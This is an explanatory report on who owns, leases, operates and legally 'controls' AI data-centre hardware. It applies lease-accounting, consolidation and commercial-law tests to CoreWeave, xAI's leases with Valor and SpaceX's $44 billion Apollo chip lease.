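# Leased AI hardware: can legal control be separated from operation?

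## What it means to own, lease and operate AI hardware

AI hardware is the computing equipment companies use to train artificial intelligence models and run them for customers. Its most expensive part is the accelerator, a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best-known supplier is the US company Nvidia. The accelerators sit in servers, which are mounted in racks, and fast network links join the racks into a cluster that can work on a single task. The cluster is housed in a data centre, a building with a large power supply and cooling.

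The firm that runs a cluster need not own it. In August 2026 Nvidia announced partnerships with BlackRock, Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and other investors, meant to bring in what Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Rallies $500 Billion Wall Street Alliance To Fuel AI Expansion*, put at more than $500 billion of outside money for AI data centres. That figure is an ambition, and the German technology site Hardwareluxx, in *NVIDIA und Finanzinvestoren*, pointed out that the partners might raise the sum over time and that it is not a firm commitment to any customer. Under the model behind these partnerships, which is already in use, an investment vehicle buys the chips and an AI company pays to use them. One party then holds title, meaning legal ownership, while another runs the machines. Their contracts determine what each can do to the hardware. Whether the law treats either as the party in "control" depends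 on tests that accountants and commercial lawyers wrote for other purposes.

### The parties around one cluster

In *AI chip financing*, the law firm Pinsent Masons describes how a lease of Nvidia chips would work. The manufacturer sells the chips to a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity that investors set up to buy and hold particular assets and to borrow against them. As the lessor, the SPV holds title to the chips and grants their use to the lessee, which pays rent. The rent repays the SPV's lenders, which include insurance companies, pension funds and credit investors. Pinsent Masons expects the SPV to divide its debt into layers, with junior lenders earning more interest than senior lenders in return for taking losses first.

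A lease deal may also include a guarantor. In Nvidia's plan, the manufacturer itself offers a residual value guarantee, which is a promise to cover the shortfall if the chips turn out to be worth less than an agreed amount. Accounts of its size differ. According to Pinsent Masons, Nvidia has committed that leased chips will keep at least 25% of their original value throughout the lease. If so, Nvidia would owe $15 on a chip that cost $100 and is now worth $10. Hardwareluxx describes a narrower guarantee, covering up to 25% of a project in individual cases. Either way, the promise is made to the financiers, and Pinsent Masons warns lessees not to assume that they can call on it. The guarantor bears a financial risk on the hardware, but the guarantee alone gives it no say over the hardware.

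Three more parties deal with the machines themselves. The site host owns or runs the building and its power supply. The operator runs the hardware day to day, with physical and administrator access. The user is the party whose workloads run on the hardware, and may be a customer of the operator.

One firm often fills several of these roles. CoreWeave, for example, is a US company that began in cryptocurrency mining and now rents out AI computing capacity. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, it leases data centres from other firms, generally for five to fifteen years, and by the end of 2025 it had installed technology equipment in them that cost $20.9 billion. So CoreWeave is a lessee of buildings, an owner of chips (largely through subsidiaries that borrow against them) and an operator, and its customers are the users.

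### Four ways to obtain computing capacity

The simplest arrangement is outright purchase. The buyer gets title, possession and use together, although the machines may still be housed in a site host's building.

With a loan secured on chips, the borrower also holds all three, but the lender has a security interest, a right to take and sell the chips if the borrower does not pay. CoreWeave finances much of its equipment this way. At the end of 2025 it owed about $9.7 billion under four loan facilities for which its GPU-owning subsidiaries had pledged substantially all their assets. The lenders also hold a pledge over the shares in those subsidiaries, so after a default they could try to take the subsidiaries as well as the chips. Even before a default, the loan terms restrict the ability of CoreWeave and the subsidiaries to sell assets, merge or take on more debt.

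Under a lease, the lessor keeps title, and the lessee gets use and usually possession, either directly or through an operator it hires. The accounting firm PwC, explaining the reasoning of the boards that wrote the modern lease standards, notes that a lessor typically cannot use or even access the asset without the lessee's consent. This limit on the legal owner lasts as long as the lease runs and the lessee pays.

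Under a cloud contract, the provider keeps title and possession, and the customer uses the machines over a network. An overview of GPU contracts on the legal publishing site Mondaq describes grades of service ranging from fully managed, where the provider runs everything including the software, to "bare metal", where the provider dedicates machines to a single customer. CoreWeave earned 98% of its 2025 revenue from committed contracts. These generally run for one to six years and typically require the customer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, much as a lease would.

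### Six powers over hardware

Title, possession and use are too coarse to show who can do what. Six separate powers give a finer picture:

- **To choose the workloads:** deciding which models the hardware trains or runs, and for whom.
- **To enter and administer:** physical access to the machines, and the administrator accounts that allow changes to their software and settings.
- **To switch off:** stopping the hardware, by command or by cutting the electricity.
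- **To move:** taking the machines to another building or country.
- **To sell:** transferring title to someone else.
- **To take back:** ending another party's use and recovering the hardware.

The table gives the usual position while everyone keeps to the contract, except in the last row. Individual deals depart from it.

| Power | Purchase | Secured loan | Lease | Cloud contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
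| Choose the workloads | Owner | Borrower | Lessee | Customer, within the provider's terms |
| Enter and administer | Owner | Borrower | Lessee or its operator | Provider; on dedicated machines the customer may run the software |
| Switch off | Owner | Borrower | Lessee or its operator | Provider; the customer can stop its own jobs |
| Move | Owner | Borrower, within the loan terms | Lessee, within the lease terms | Provider |
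| Sell | Owner | Borrower, within the loan terms | Lessor, subject to the lease | Provider |
| Take back | No one else | Lender, after a default | Lessor, after a default or at the end of the term | Provider, by ending access |

The table has no column for the site host, but in all four arrangements the host may be able to cut the power or lock the door, whatever its contract allows. The operator's physical abilities can also differ from its legal rights, since an administrator who has no right to choose the workloads can often still see or stop them.

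A lessor can reserve some influence in the contract. The accounting rules recognise "protective rights", such as limits on where the customer may use the asset, required operating practices, or a duty to tell the supplier about changes in use. A chip lessor could in principle ban certain workloads in the lease in the same way. It would have a claim if the lessee broke the ban, but it might not be able to detect the breach.

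### Control of an asset: the lease standards

Two accounting standards define a lease in terms of control. Deloitte's *FASB's New Standard Brings Most Leases Onto the Balance Sheet* quotes the definition in ASC 842, the US standard set by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Under that definition, a lease is any contract in which a customer pays for "the right to control the use" of particular property or equipment for a set period. The international equivalent, the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases* (IFRS 16), uses nearly the same wording: "the right to control the use of an identified asset".

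Under both standards, to control an asset a customer must have both the right to substantially all the economic benefits from using it and the right to direct that use. Deloitte's *3.4 Right to Control the Use of the Identified Asset* gives a US example in which a utility agrees to buy all the electricity a gas-fired plant produces, whatever the volume. The utility still may not control the plant, because it may have no say in how the plant runs.

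A party directs the use of an asset if it can change how and for what purpose the asset is used during the contract. The IFRS Foundation's list of relevant decisions covers what the asset produces, when, where, whether it produces anything, and how much, but not operation or maintenance. In one of the foundation's *IFRS 16 Leases Illustrative Examples*, the owner crews and maintains a ship that the customer may not operate itself. The customer still controls the ship's use because it chooses the cargo, ports and sailing dates for five years. Similarly, the operator of an AI cluster can hold all the passwords and keys without controlling the cluster's use in the accounting sense.

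An exception applies when the contract or the asset's design already fixes how and for what purpose the asset will be used. The customer can then have control because it operates the asset or because it designed it. One example is a solar farm that the customer designed and the supplier runs. The farm's design, rather than anyone's day-to-day decisions, determines whether it produces electricity. This exception seems less likely to apply to a general-purpose AI cluster, because its user can change the workload every day.

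Under the older US standard, ASC 840, a customer could have a lease if it controlled physical access to an asset and took more than a minor share of its output. Under ASC 842, Deloitte explains, controlling access is no longer enough by itself. For example, a household with a developer's solar panels on its roof controls access to the panels but might not direct their use.

### When a cloud contract is a lease

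These definitions distinguish renting a machine from buying a service that runs on one. The distinction matters because a lease puts an asset and a debt on the customer's balance sheet, whereas under a service contract the hardware appears only in the provider's accounts.

To contain a lease, a contract must first depend on an identified asset. In Deloitte's *3.3 Identified Asset*, a customer with the right to use "Server ABC123" has an identified asset because the contract names the machine. A customer with the right to any server of a given specification does not have an explicitly identified asset, but may have an implicit one if the supplier owns only one suitable machine. A share of a larger asset counts if it is physically distinct, like a floor of a building. Otherwise it must amount to substantially all of the asset's capacity, for which Deloitte generally uses a threshold of 90%,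 so the right to 93% of a gas pipeline's capacity qualifies but the right to 26% does not.

The supplier must also lack a substantive right to substitute another asset. Under the US test, as described in Deloitte's *Differences Between ASC 842 and Previous Guidance Under ASC 840*, the supplier has such a right only if it can practically make the swap and would gain economically from it. IFRS 16 has the same two conditions, and under it replacing a machine for repair or upgrade does not count. In the IFRS Foundation's railway example, the customer has a lease if the carrier must provide ten particular cars for five years and can swap one only when it needs servicing. If the carrier promises only to move a set quantity of goods, and draws cars for each trip from a large pool in its own yard, the customer is buying freight capacity.

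Finally, the customer must direct the use of the equipment and receive substantially all the benefits. Two examples from the same collection both involve a supplier's servers on the customer's premises, but differ in who decides how they are used. In one, a telecommunications company uses its servers to deliver a network service of an agreed quality and can reconfigure or replace them as it likes, so there is no lease. In the other, the customer has a particular server for three years and decides which data to store on it and how to fit it into its business, so the contract is a lease.

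CoreWeave classifies its contracts as services rather than leases because, according to its annual report, generally either there is no identified asset or the customers do not control or direct the use of the underlying hardware. This is easy to accept for a customer that rents a few GPUs by the hour, but less obvious for the largest contracts. Lockwood, a researcher who keeps public notes on computing companies, writes that CoreWeave in practice sells whole clusters for fixed terms averaging four years, with exclusive access to perhaps 95% of the GPUs guaranteed each month. If such a contract names one cluster, 95% of it is above Deloitte's threshold. The case against a lease would then have to rest on substitution of the hardware or on who directs its use. Substitution costs less when the machines are on the supplier's premises, which helps CoreWeave, but a supplier can hardly swap a whole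 cluster when chips are scarce and it has no spare one. The customer also presumably chooses what to train, which suggests that it directs the use.

CoreWeave's accounting may still be right, because the answer depends on contract terms and the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. The customer and the supplier can also reach different answers about the same machines. Under IFRS 16, a customer that cannot readily tell whether the supplier's right to substitute is substantive must presume that it is not, while the supplier knows whether it is.

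### Control of an entity: the consolidation rules

A different US standard, ASC 810, governs when one company must include another in its accounts. For many SPVs, shareholder votes do not show who is in charge. Accountants call such a company a variable interest entity and look for its "primary beneficiary", the party that both has power over the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and is exposed to losses or benefits that could be significant to the entity.

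According to its accounts, CoreWeave took a 15% stake in June 2025 in a joint venture to build a data centre campus in New Jersey, with a developer holding the other 85%. CoreWeave manages construction and property for the venture, has agreed to lease the finished campus for 15 years, and may have to contribute up to $200 million if outside financing falls short. Despite this exposure, CoreWeave leaves the venture out of its consolidated accounts because it says it lacks power over the activities that matter most.

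Deloitte notes that a lessee must have substantially all the benefits of using the asset, whereas an entity's primary beneficiary needs only a potentially significant share of its gains or losses. If unrelated parties truly share power over an entity, none of them controls it under ASC 810. A company can therefore control the use of a cluster for years without controlling the SPV that owns it. This separation is central to the accounts of Meta's Hyperion data centre.

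### Lease or disguised loan: the commercial-law test

US commercial law also raises the question of whether the lessor really owns the goods. A lender can disguise a loan as a lease, with the "rent" as repayments and the "title" as collateral. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that states enact with local variations, deals with this in section 1-203. According to the code's official comments, published by CALI, the drafters wanted to settle an issue that had considerably confused the courts.

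New York's version, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Lease Distinguished From Security Interest* (2014), leaves the question to the facts of each case but lays down one firm rule. A "lease" creates a security interest if the lessee cannot terminate its obligation to pay during the term and at least one of four further conditions holds:

- the original term lasts at least as long as the remaining economic life of the goods;
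- the lessee must renew for the rest of that life or must become the owner;
- the lessee may renew for the rest of that life for little or nothing extra;
- the lessee may become the owner for little or nothing extra.

If a lessee cannot cancel a five-year lease of servers and has an option to buy them for $1 at the end, the lease is a secured loan. An option to buy the servers at their market value at that time does not turn the lease into a loan.

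The statute also lists features that do not by themselves make a lease a loan, so a lessor can pass nearly all the burdens of ownership to the lessee and still own the goods. The lessee may bear the risk of loss and may pay the taxes, insurance and maintenance, as it does under a triple-net lease. The rent may add up to the full value of the goods.

The term "economic life" is hard to apply to AI chips because nobody is sure how long that life is. CoreWeave depreciates its computing equipment over six years, but used five until 2023. Pinsent Masons reports that lenders have usually wanted full repayment within three to five years, while Nvidia points to six-year-old A100 chips still in commercial use. A five-year lease of new chips that the lessee cannot cancel is a disguised loan if the chips' economic life is five years, but this condition does not apply if it is six. The parties must judge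 by the facts at the time of signing, so later changes in chip prices do not affect the classification.

The legal publisher Nolo explains that if the deal is a loan, Article 9 of the code, on secured lending, applies instead of Article 2A, on leases, and other creditors may have claims on the goods. Whether the deal is a loan or a lease therefore affects what a financier can do after a default, a current issue in SpaceX's $44 billion chip lease. It does not determine the accounting treatment. The Equipment Leasing and Finance Association (ELFA), a US trade body, lists tax, accounting and commercial law as three separate views of one lease, each with its own rule and purpose. Accountants have their own version of the disguised loan, the failed sale and leaseback, which is relevant to xAI's deal with the investment firm Valor.

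### Why the split matters for governance

Suppose an SPV holds title to a cluster, an AI company leases it, a contractor operates it, and a start-up rents part of the capacity to train a model. A law that places duties on the "owner" applies to the SPV, which may have no technical staff and no right to enter the building. If the duties fall on the "operator", they apply to the contractor, which can switch the machines off but does not decide what they are used for. If they fall on whoever "controls" the hardware, that is the AI company under the lease standards, but it might be an investor behind the SPV under the consolidation rules. The commercial code might also treat the AI company as the owner from the start.

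Companies already face this problem with export controls. Pinsent Masons writes that when the lessor keeps title, questions may arise over which party is responsible for regulatory compliance, how to arrange end-user certificates, and how to treat chips that move to a new lessee when a lease ends. The firm advises the parties to settle these matters in the lease. That is sensible for them, but a private contract can only divide the work and cost of compliance, not determine whom the law holds responsible.

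The same ambiguity affects compute accounting, which estimates how much AI computing capacity exists and attributes it to different parties. An analyst could credit CoreWeave's chips to CoreWeave, which holds title to them, or to the customers who use them. Either method can be defended, but adding a provider's chips to the capacity its customers report counts the same chips twice.

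## xAI's sale and leaseback with Valor

Between October 2025 and April 2026, CTC, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, signed three leases for AI hardware with Valor Equity Partners, a US investment firm. CTC must pay Valor about $20.2 billion in total under the leases. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026. SpaceX treats at least the first two leases as loans in its accounts and keeps the chips on its balance sheet, although Valor's founder promotes the fund behind the leases as an owner of computing equipment.

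### Who paid for the chips

The asset manager Apollo described one of the purchases in some detail in an announcement that appears in tED magazine's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*. A Valor fund called Valor Compute Infrastructure (VCI) was to spend $5.4 billion on data-centre hardware, including Nvidia's GB200 chips, and lease it to an xAI subsidiary for training Grok. Funds managed by Apollo, which later took part in SpaceX's $44 billion chip lease, led a $3.5 billion financing for VCI. The other $1.9 billion presumably came from VCI's own investors.

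Nvidia was one of those investors, as an "anchor limited partner". A limited partner puts money into a fund and shares in its gains, but usually leaves decisions to the fund's manager, here Valor. Nvidia made the chips and had a stake in the fund that bought them, but neither role by itself allows it to decide what the chips do.

The lease is triple-net, which leaves upkeep to the lessee, so VCI does not need engineers to earn its return. That return depends on the rent and on what the hardware is worth when the lease ends. Apollo calls its part "downside-protected", which suggests it gets its money before VCI's partners do, but Apollo did not explain what protects it.

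SpaceX disclosed the size of all three leases before it listed on the stock market in June 2026:

| Lease | Signed | Total payments | Initial debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | October 2025, amended in November | $6,986 million | About $5,300 million (estimate) |
| Second | January 2026, amended in February | $6,633 million | $5,365 million |
| Third | April 2026 | $6,587 million | Not given |

The estimate for the first lease is based on CTC's remaining debt at the end of 2025, which was $4,507 million. CTC had paid $885 million during the year, about $66 million of it interest, so its debt probably started at around $5.3 billion. Apollo's figure of $5.4 billion could therefore refer to either of the first two leases.

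It is less clear who guarantees the leases. In *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion*, a *Fortune* article, Roytburg (2026) writes that SpaceX guarantees the payments, and infers that xAI needed its parent's help because it could not get such financing on its own credit. The dates do not support this for the first lease, because SpaceX was not yet xAI's parent. SpaceX's accounts for 2025 instead name X.AI Corp., a company within the xAI group, as the guarantor, and only for "certain" of CTC's obligations. The later description of all three leases names the guarantor as SpaceX "or one of its subsidiaries", which now include X.AI Corp. So Valor may have a claim on SpaceX itself under all, some or none of the leases.

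These guarantees cover CTC's payments and other duties under the leases. Unlike Nvidia's residual value guarantee, they do not cover a fall in the chips' price.

### Why the deal failed as a sale

SpaceX describes the first transaction as a sale and leaseback of CTC's own AI infrastructure. For accounting purposes, this implies that CTC controlled the hardware before transferring it to Valor and leasing it back. ASC 842-40, part of the US lease standard, allows the seller to record a sale only if the buyer obtains control of the asset.

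A sale and leaseback must first pass the test for an ordinary sale of goods. This test resembles the control test for leases but covers all of the asset's remaining benefits, not only those during a lease term. Legal title is one sign of control, along with possession and the risks and rewards of ownership. A leaseback does not automatically prevent a sale, because an owner can rent out what it has just bought. But there is no sale if the leaseback is a finance lease, meaning one that passes most of the asset's value or useful life to the lessee, because the seller would get back nearly everything it sold.

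A seller's option to buy the asset back also prevents the transfer from counting as a sale, unless the price is the market value at the time of repurchase and similar assets are readily available. SpaceX gave a different reason, which was that the leasebacks "would have been deemed finance leases".

Any one of five features makes a lease a finance lease for the lessee:

- title passes to the lessee by the end of the term;
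- the lessee has an option to buy that it is reasonably certain to use;
- the term covers the major part of the asset's remaining economic life;
- the present value of the payments, plus any residual value the lessee guarantees, is at least substantially all of the asset's fair value;
- the asset is so specialised that the lessor would have no other use for it after the lease.

For the third and fourth features, companies customarily use thresholds of 75% of the remaining life and 90% of the fair value. The standard treats these percentages as reasonable but does not require them.

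### A worked example

Suppose the hardware is worth 100 and the lessee makes five payments of 23, one at the end of each year. The payments total 115, but money paid later is worth less today. At a discount rate of 8%, their present values are 21.3 (23 ÷ 1.08), 19.7 (23 ÷ 1.08²), 18.3, 16.9 and 15.7, which add up to about 92. That is more than 90% of the hardware's value, so the leaseback is a finance lease and no sale has taken place. The "seller" keeps the hardware on its books and records the 100 it received as a debt.

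The buyer still bears some risk on the hardware. The lease payments return 92 of its 100 in present value, and the other 8 must come from the machines. To earn 8% a year overall, the buyer has to get about 12 for them when the lease ends. It earns more if they sell for 20 and less if they are worthless.

The result is sensitive to the discount rate. At 9% the payments are worth 89.5, just under the threshold. A lessee must use the rate built into the lease if it can readily determine that rate, and otherwise the rate at which it could borrow against similar collateral. xAI sold secured notes at 12.5% in June 2025, and at that rate the payments in the example are worth 82.

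CTC's payments look heavier than those in the example. Under the second lease it pays about 124 for every 100 borrowed. If the lease runs for five years with equal payments at the end of each year, and the hardware was worth what Valor paid, the present value of the payments is 99 at a discount rate of 8% and 88 at 12.5%. The present value may be higher, because CTC seems to pay early. It had paid an eighth of the first lease's total by the end of 2025, less than three months after signing.

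The test based on economic life does not require a discount rate. SpaceX says the third lease runs for five years. If the first two run as long, and the chips last six years, the period over which CoreWeave depreciates its own, each lease covers 83% of the chips' life and is a finance lease by this test alone. SpaceX did not specify which feature determined the classification.

### How the debt grew

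Because the transaction did not qualify as a sale under accounting rules, SpaceX keeps the hardware in its accounts as property and equipment and treats each lease payment as part interest and part loan repayment. A buyer that follows the same rule would record a loan to CTC instead of the chips.

| Date | Due within a year | Due later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $455 million | $4,052 million | $4,507 million |
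| 31 March 2026 | $1,121 million | $7,920 million | $9,041 million |
| 30 June 2026 | $2,039 million | $11,290 million | $13,329 million |

The second lease explains the increase by March. The June figures come from the second-quarter results of SpaceX (2026), which give debt to all related parties without naming Valor, but at the end of 2025 the same balance-sheet lines matched the Valor debt exactly. The third lease, signed on 24 April, probably explains the rise by June, which would mean that SpaceX treats that lease as a failed sale too. Interest on related-party debt grew from $186 million in the first quarter to $327 million in the second.

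According to Roytburg, the auditor, PwC, "refused" to accept a normal lease and forced SpaceX to record the debt. SpaceX says only that the first transaction "was deemed to be a failed sale-leaseback transaction", and its notes on debt and related parties don't mention the auditor. Management prepares a company's accounts, and the auditor gives an opinion on them. PwC may have objected in private, but SpaceX's finance staff could also have applied the rule themselves and used the same wording.

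Roytburg also writes that a successful sale would have kept the financing off the balance sheet. That was largely true under the older US lease standard, but not under ASC 842. If the sale had succeeded, CTC would have removed the hardware from its books but still recorded a lease liability for future rent. That liability might have differed in size from the financing liability, but investors would still have seen it.

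### What Valor can still do

The accountants concluded that control of the hardware had not passed to Valor. That conclusion does not return title to CTC or cancel any right Valor has to repossess the chips. Title and repossession depend on the contracts and on commercial law. SpaceX's description of the leases covers the payments and guarantees but not the terms for default, relocation or purchase.

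The best public evidence that Valor holds title is a statement in tED magazine by its founder and chief executive, Antonio Gracias, offering VCI's investors "upside through ownership of the compute assets". Investors get that upside only if the fund recovers the hardware, or at least its market value, when the lease ends. They would get none if CTC had an option to buy everything for $1. But Gracias was promoting the fund, and his statement is weaker evidence than the contract would be.

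In the worked example, a deal can fail to count as a sale in the accounts and still be a true lease in court. If the chips will last six years and the lessee has no right to renew or buy cheaply, a five-year term does not trigger the rule in New York's commercial code that automatically treats some leases as loans, even though the rent covers 92% of the hardware's value. A court could still find a disguised loan from the other facts.

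Valor could probably take the hardware after a default whether it was a true lessor or a secured lender. As a true lessor, it would be recovering its own property. As a secured lender, it would have to credit the proceeds against the debt, return any surplus, and possibly compete with CTC's other creditors. Such competition was a real possibility in late 2025, when CTC also guaranteed about $5 billion of xAI's other borrowing. SpaceX repaid that debt in March 2026.

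The following table gives the likely position for each of the six powers, assuming that Valor does hold title.

| Power | Likely holder | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the workloads | CTC and the rest of xAI | xAI uses the chips to train Grok |
| Enter and administer | CTC and the rest of xAI | The chips stand in xAI's own data centres; Valor also has some form of access agreement |
| Switch off | CTC and the rest of xAI | Follows from running the machines |
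| Move | CTC, perhaps only with Valor's consent | Usual lease terms; the actual terms are not public |
| Sell | Valor, subject to the lease | Follows from title |
| Take back | Valor, after a default or at the end of the term | Usual lease terms; a purchase option for CTC could limit this |

The access agreements are the least certain part of the arrangement. SpaceX lists "equipment lease, sublease, and access agreements" between xAI subsidiaries and Valor, but doesn't say what the last two kinds allow. A financier whose chips are in the lessee's building has reason to want a right of entry, since it might otherwise be unable to reach machines it owns. If that is the purpose of the access agreements, Valor may be able to inspect or remove hardware, but that would not mean it can log in to the machines or see what they are running.

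Valor also seems unlikely to use its power to take the chips back while SpaceX can pay. SpaceX held $100 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June 2026, more than seven times its related-party debt. Even if SpaceX has not guaranteed the leases directly, it has a strong reason to keep xAI's main computing hardware running.

The lessor is also close to the lessee. Gracias sits on SpaceX's board and, with Valor's entities, held 7.3% of its Class A shares before it went public. Robert Willens, an accounting and tax expert at Columbia Business School, told Roytburg that SpaceX promises that its dealings with Tesla, another Musk company, are on terms no worse than an outsider would offer, but makes no such promise about Valor. Willens suggested that the lease payments could work as a "disguised dividend" to an insider.

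The interest supports that suspicion somewhat but doesn't prove it. The second-quarter charge implies a rate of very roughly 10% to 12% a year, slightly less than xAI paid on its secured notes in 2025 but well above the 5.855% average on the bonds SpaceX sold in June 2026. Part of the gap may be fair payment for the risk that the chips lose value.

The connection matters to a regulator even if the price is fair. A rule that relied on the legal owner to restrain the user would here depend on a fund whose manager is a director of the user's parent company. A registry based on title would probably list the chips under VCI, while an analyst using balance sheets would attribute them to SpaceX. Adding the two totals would count the same chips twice, and the capacity that SpaceX rents to other AI companies could add to the overcount.

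## SpaceX's $44 billion chip lease

On 24 October 2026 SpaceX committed to lease AI hardware from an entity that Apollo manages. The hardware will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, a newer generation than the GB200 chips in the Valor deal. In November Apollo and the investment bank Goldman Sachs raised about $44 billion to buy the hardware, and on 1 December SpaceX signed the lease. SpaceX chooses the data centres, runs the machines and pays for their upkeep. It can apparently buy them for a nominal sum when the lease ends. If so, US commercial law would probably treat SpaceX as the owner from the start and the lessor as a lender.

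### Who borrows and who buys

Investors lend to Saturn Funding Trust, an SPV that issues notes, a form of tradable debt. UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026), citing CNBC, says Saturn passes the money to a second entity, which buys the chips and leases them to SpaceX. Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* says Saturn buys the chips itself and is owned by WHCO, a company that lends against assets. The two-entity account better fits SpaceX's own description. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in a Form 8-K notice on 26 October that the Apollo-managed entity would both buy the equipment and lease it out, according to OKdiario's *SpaceX se compromete a alquilar por unos 40.000 millones de dólares* (2026).

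The equipment will arrive in batches, each with its own lease schedule of five to five and a quarter years. Leasing will start in the first half of 2027, according to *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* (Miller, 2026). Musk wrote on 25 October that SpaceX had "closed" the financing (Sriram, *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing*). At that point there was only a commitment, because the interest rate had not been set and nobody had signed the lease.

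Saturn's notes are off SpaceX's balance sheet, as press reports often say, but a representative of the rating agency KBRA told CNBC that SpaceX will have to recognise the related liabilities once the leases begin. SpaceX's accounts will therefore show a large debt to the lessor rather than to the noteholders.

### Why the totals differ

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About $32 billion | Notes sold to investors on 19 November |
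| About $40 billion | Principal that SpaceX expected in October to repay through the rent |
| $40.2 billion | Securities that Saturn first planned to issue |
| $43 billion or $44 billion | The whole financing after investors asked for more |
| $47.3 billion | Cost of the chips in the earlier plan |
| $51.3 billion | Maximum cost of the equipment under the signed lease |

Most of the gaps between the reported figures come from a down payment. Faisal (2026) writes in *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo* that SpaceX pays 15% of each batch's cost as initial rent before the lessor buys the equipment, so the lessor has to finance the other 85%. For $47.3 billion of chips, that is $40.2 billion, the amount Saturn first planned to issue. For $51.3 billion of equipment, it is $43.6 billion. Some outlets seem to have rounded this down to $43 billion, while CNA gives Apollo and Goldman's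 rounded figure of about $44 billion.

The smaller figure of $32 billion covers only three classes of notes. *SpaceX Anleihe* (2026), a German market report, lists them at about $4.4 billion, $25.2 billion and $2.6 billion. It also mentions a senior secured loan and further classes of notes, which could account for the rest.

Under the signed lease, SpaceX pays $15 up front for every $100 of equipment. It repays the remaining $85 in 19 quarterly instalments of about $4.50, plus interest at roughly 8.28% a year on the outstanding balance. The first interest charge is about $1.80 (2.07% of $85), and the charges shrink as the debt falls. Interest totals about $17.60, so SpaceX pays about $117.60 in all, or about $60 billion on $51.3 billion of equipment.

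### A lease that is probably a loan

After the last instalment, the lessor has recovered the full price of the equipment with interest. That would explain why SpaceX can then buy it "for nominal consideration", as Faisal reports. His statement that Apollo's vehicle gets "five years of GPU residual value" is hard to reconcile with this, because if SpaceX can buy the chips for next to nothing, any value left in them at the end belongs in practice to SpaceX.

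Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a lease with a cheap purchase option is a secured loan unless the lessee can terminate its obligation to pay. SpaceX can end a batch's lease early, but only by paying the outstanding balance plus a "make-whole" sum that compensates the lenders for lost interest. A court would probably treat that as early repayment of a loan, because SpaceX has to pay the debt whether or not it ends the lease early.

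If the deal is a loan, the contract may still call the Apollo entity the owner, but the label has little effect between the two parties. Section 9-202 of the code applies the rules on secured lending whether the creditor or the debtor holds title. The lessor must protect itself against SpaceX's other creditors, normally by filing a public notice that names the debtor and describes the collateral. Many equipment lessors file one as a precaution even when they believe they have a true lease.

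A rule for the "owner" of AI hardware could therefore apply to the Apollo entity if the contract determines ownership, or to SpaceX if the commercial code does.

### What the lessor decides while SpaceX pays

Tom's Hardware describes the deal as a "triple-net, hell-or-high-water finance lease". The triple-net terms make SpaceX responsible for upkeep, as in the Valor deal. The hell-or-high-water clause requires SpaceX to keep paying even if the chips break or become obsolete. UDN's *SpaceX發債320億美元買輝達晶片 銀行先設防* adds that SpaceX must also keep paying after natural disasters and other events beyond its control.

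US commercial law has a similar rule. Under Article 2A, a finance lease is one in which the lessee picks the goods, a third party supplies them, and the lessor only provides the money. (This meaning of "finance lease" is unrelated to the accounting test.) Once a lessee accepts business equipment under such a lease, section 2A-407 makes its promise to pay irrevocable. But Article 2A covers only true leases, so if the SpaceX deal is a loan, the financiers must rely on the clause in the contract.

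Under these terms, the lessor decides almost nothing about the machines. It does not choose the site, the repairs or the workloads, and a badly run cluster costs it nothing as long as SpaceX can pay. It probably has the most leverage before each delivery, when it still holds the money. A financier that pays batch by batch usually sets conditions for each payment, and could refuse to fund later batches if SpaceX broke the terms of earlier ones.

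The clause could also affect a government's attempt to shut down the cluster. If SpaceX must pay despite events beyond its control, a shutdown order would probably not release it from the rent, which Faisal puts at about $12.5 billion for the first full year. SpaceX would then have a strong financial reason to resist the order or ask for compensation. The lessor would have no reason to take either side unless the shutdown threatened SpaceX's ability to pay.

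The credit ratings show that the deal depends little on the chips. Moody's rated the senior notes A3, one step above SpaceX's own rating, and gave the next class a preliminary rating equal to SpaceX's. The claim on the hardware and the other protections therefore raise the senior notes by a single step. According to El Cronista's *El sueño espacial de Musk choca con sus prestamistas*, the agencies based the A-level ratings partly on the hell-or-high-water terms.

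Investors were more cautious, demanding about 8.3% a year on the largest class of notes when SpaceX's ordinary debt due in 2031 yielded about 7.2%. The notes are better rated and backed by collateral, so they would normally yield less. Davis Hebert of the research firm CreditSights attributed the high rate partly to a wish to attract traditional bond investors. The deal is also very large and its structure is new, so the extra yield is weak evidence that investors think the chips are worthless as security.

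### Where the chips may go

SpaceX selects the data centres. Moody's says the planned sites are in the United States, mostly owned by SpaceX, and controlled and operated by it. These are SpaceX's plans, which the lease may or may not require it to follow. SpaceX's notice of the signed lease, as Faisal reports, doesn't list the sites or the number of chips, so an analyst can't use it to count or locate the chips.

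El Cronista reports that the lenders tried to ban SpaceX from launching the chips into space, because they could not recover and sell chips in orbit after a default. It is unclear whether the final documents include the ban. SpaceX says it plans to use these chips on Earth.

The worry has some basis. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Is Taking More Control Of Nvidia Hardware, SemiAnalysis Says* reports that Nvidia and SpaceX are adapting the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPU packages, for SpaceX's first AI satellite. On 25 November the US communications regulator approved up to a million satellites for orbital data centres. SpaceX expects to launch the first satellite as early as 2028, according to finanzen.at's *SpaceX Wants Data Centers in Orbit and a Cell Network* (2026). The leased chips would then be about a year old, and SpaceX would still owe most of the money.

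Even so, the danger to the lenders seems small. Satellite hardware needs different cooling, power supply and protection, so SpaceX would have to rebuild leased racks before launching them, and using new chips would be easier. SpaceX would still owe rent on anything it launched, so the lenders would lose only if it both put the chips in orbit and stopped paying. If SpaceX's plans are as it describes them, a ban would barely restrict it, so a lender could reasonably ask for one.

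A ban on moving chips also works only if the lessor finds out about a move in time. A truck journey between two SpaceX buildings would be much easier to hide than a rocket launch. Equipment leases often require the lessor's consent before a move and give the lessor a right to inspect, but neither term appears in the published accounts of this deal.

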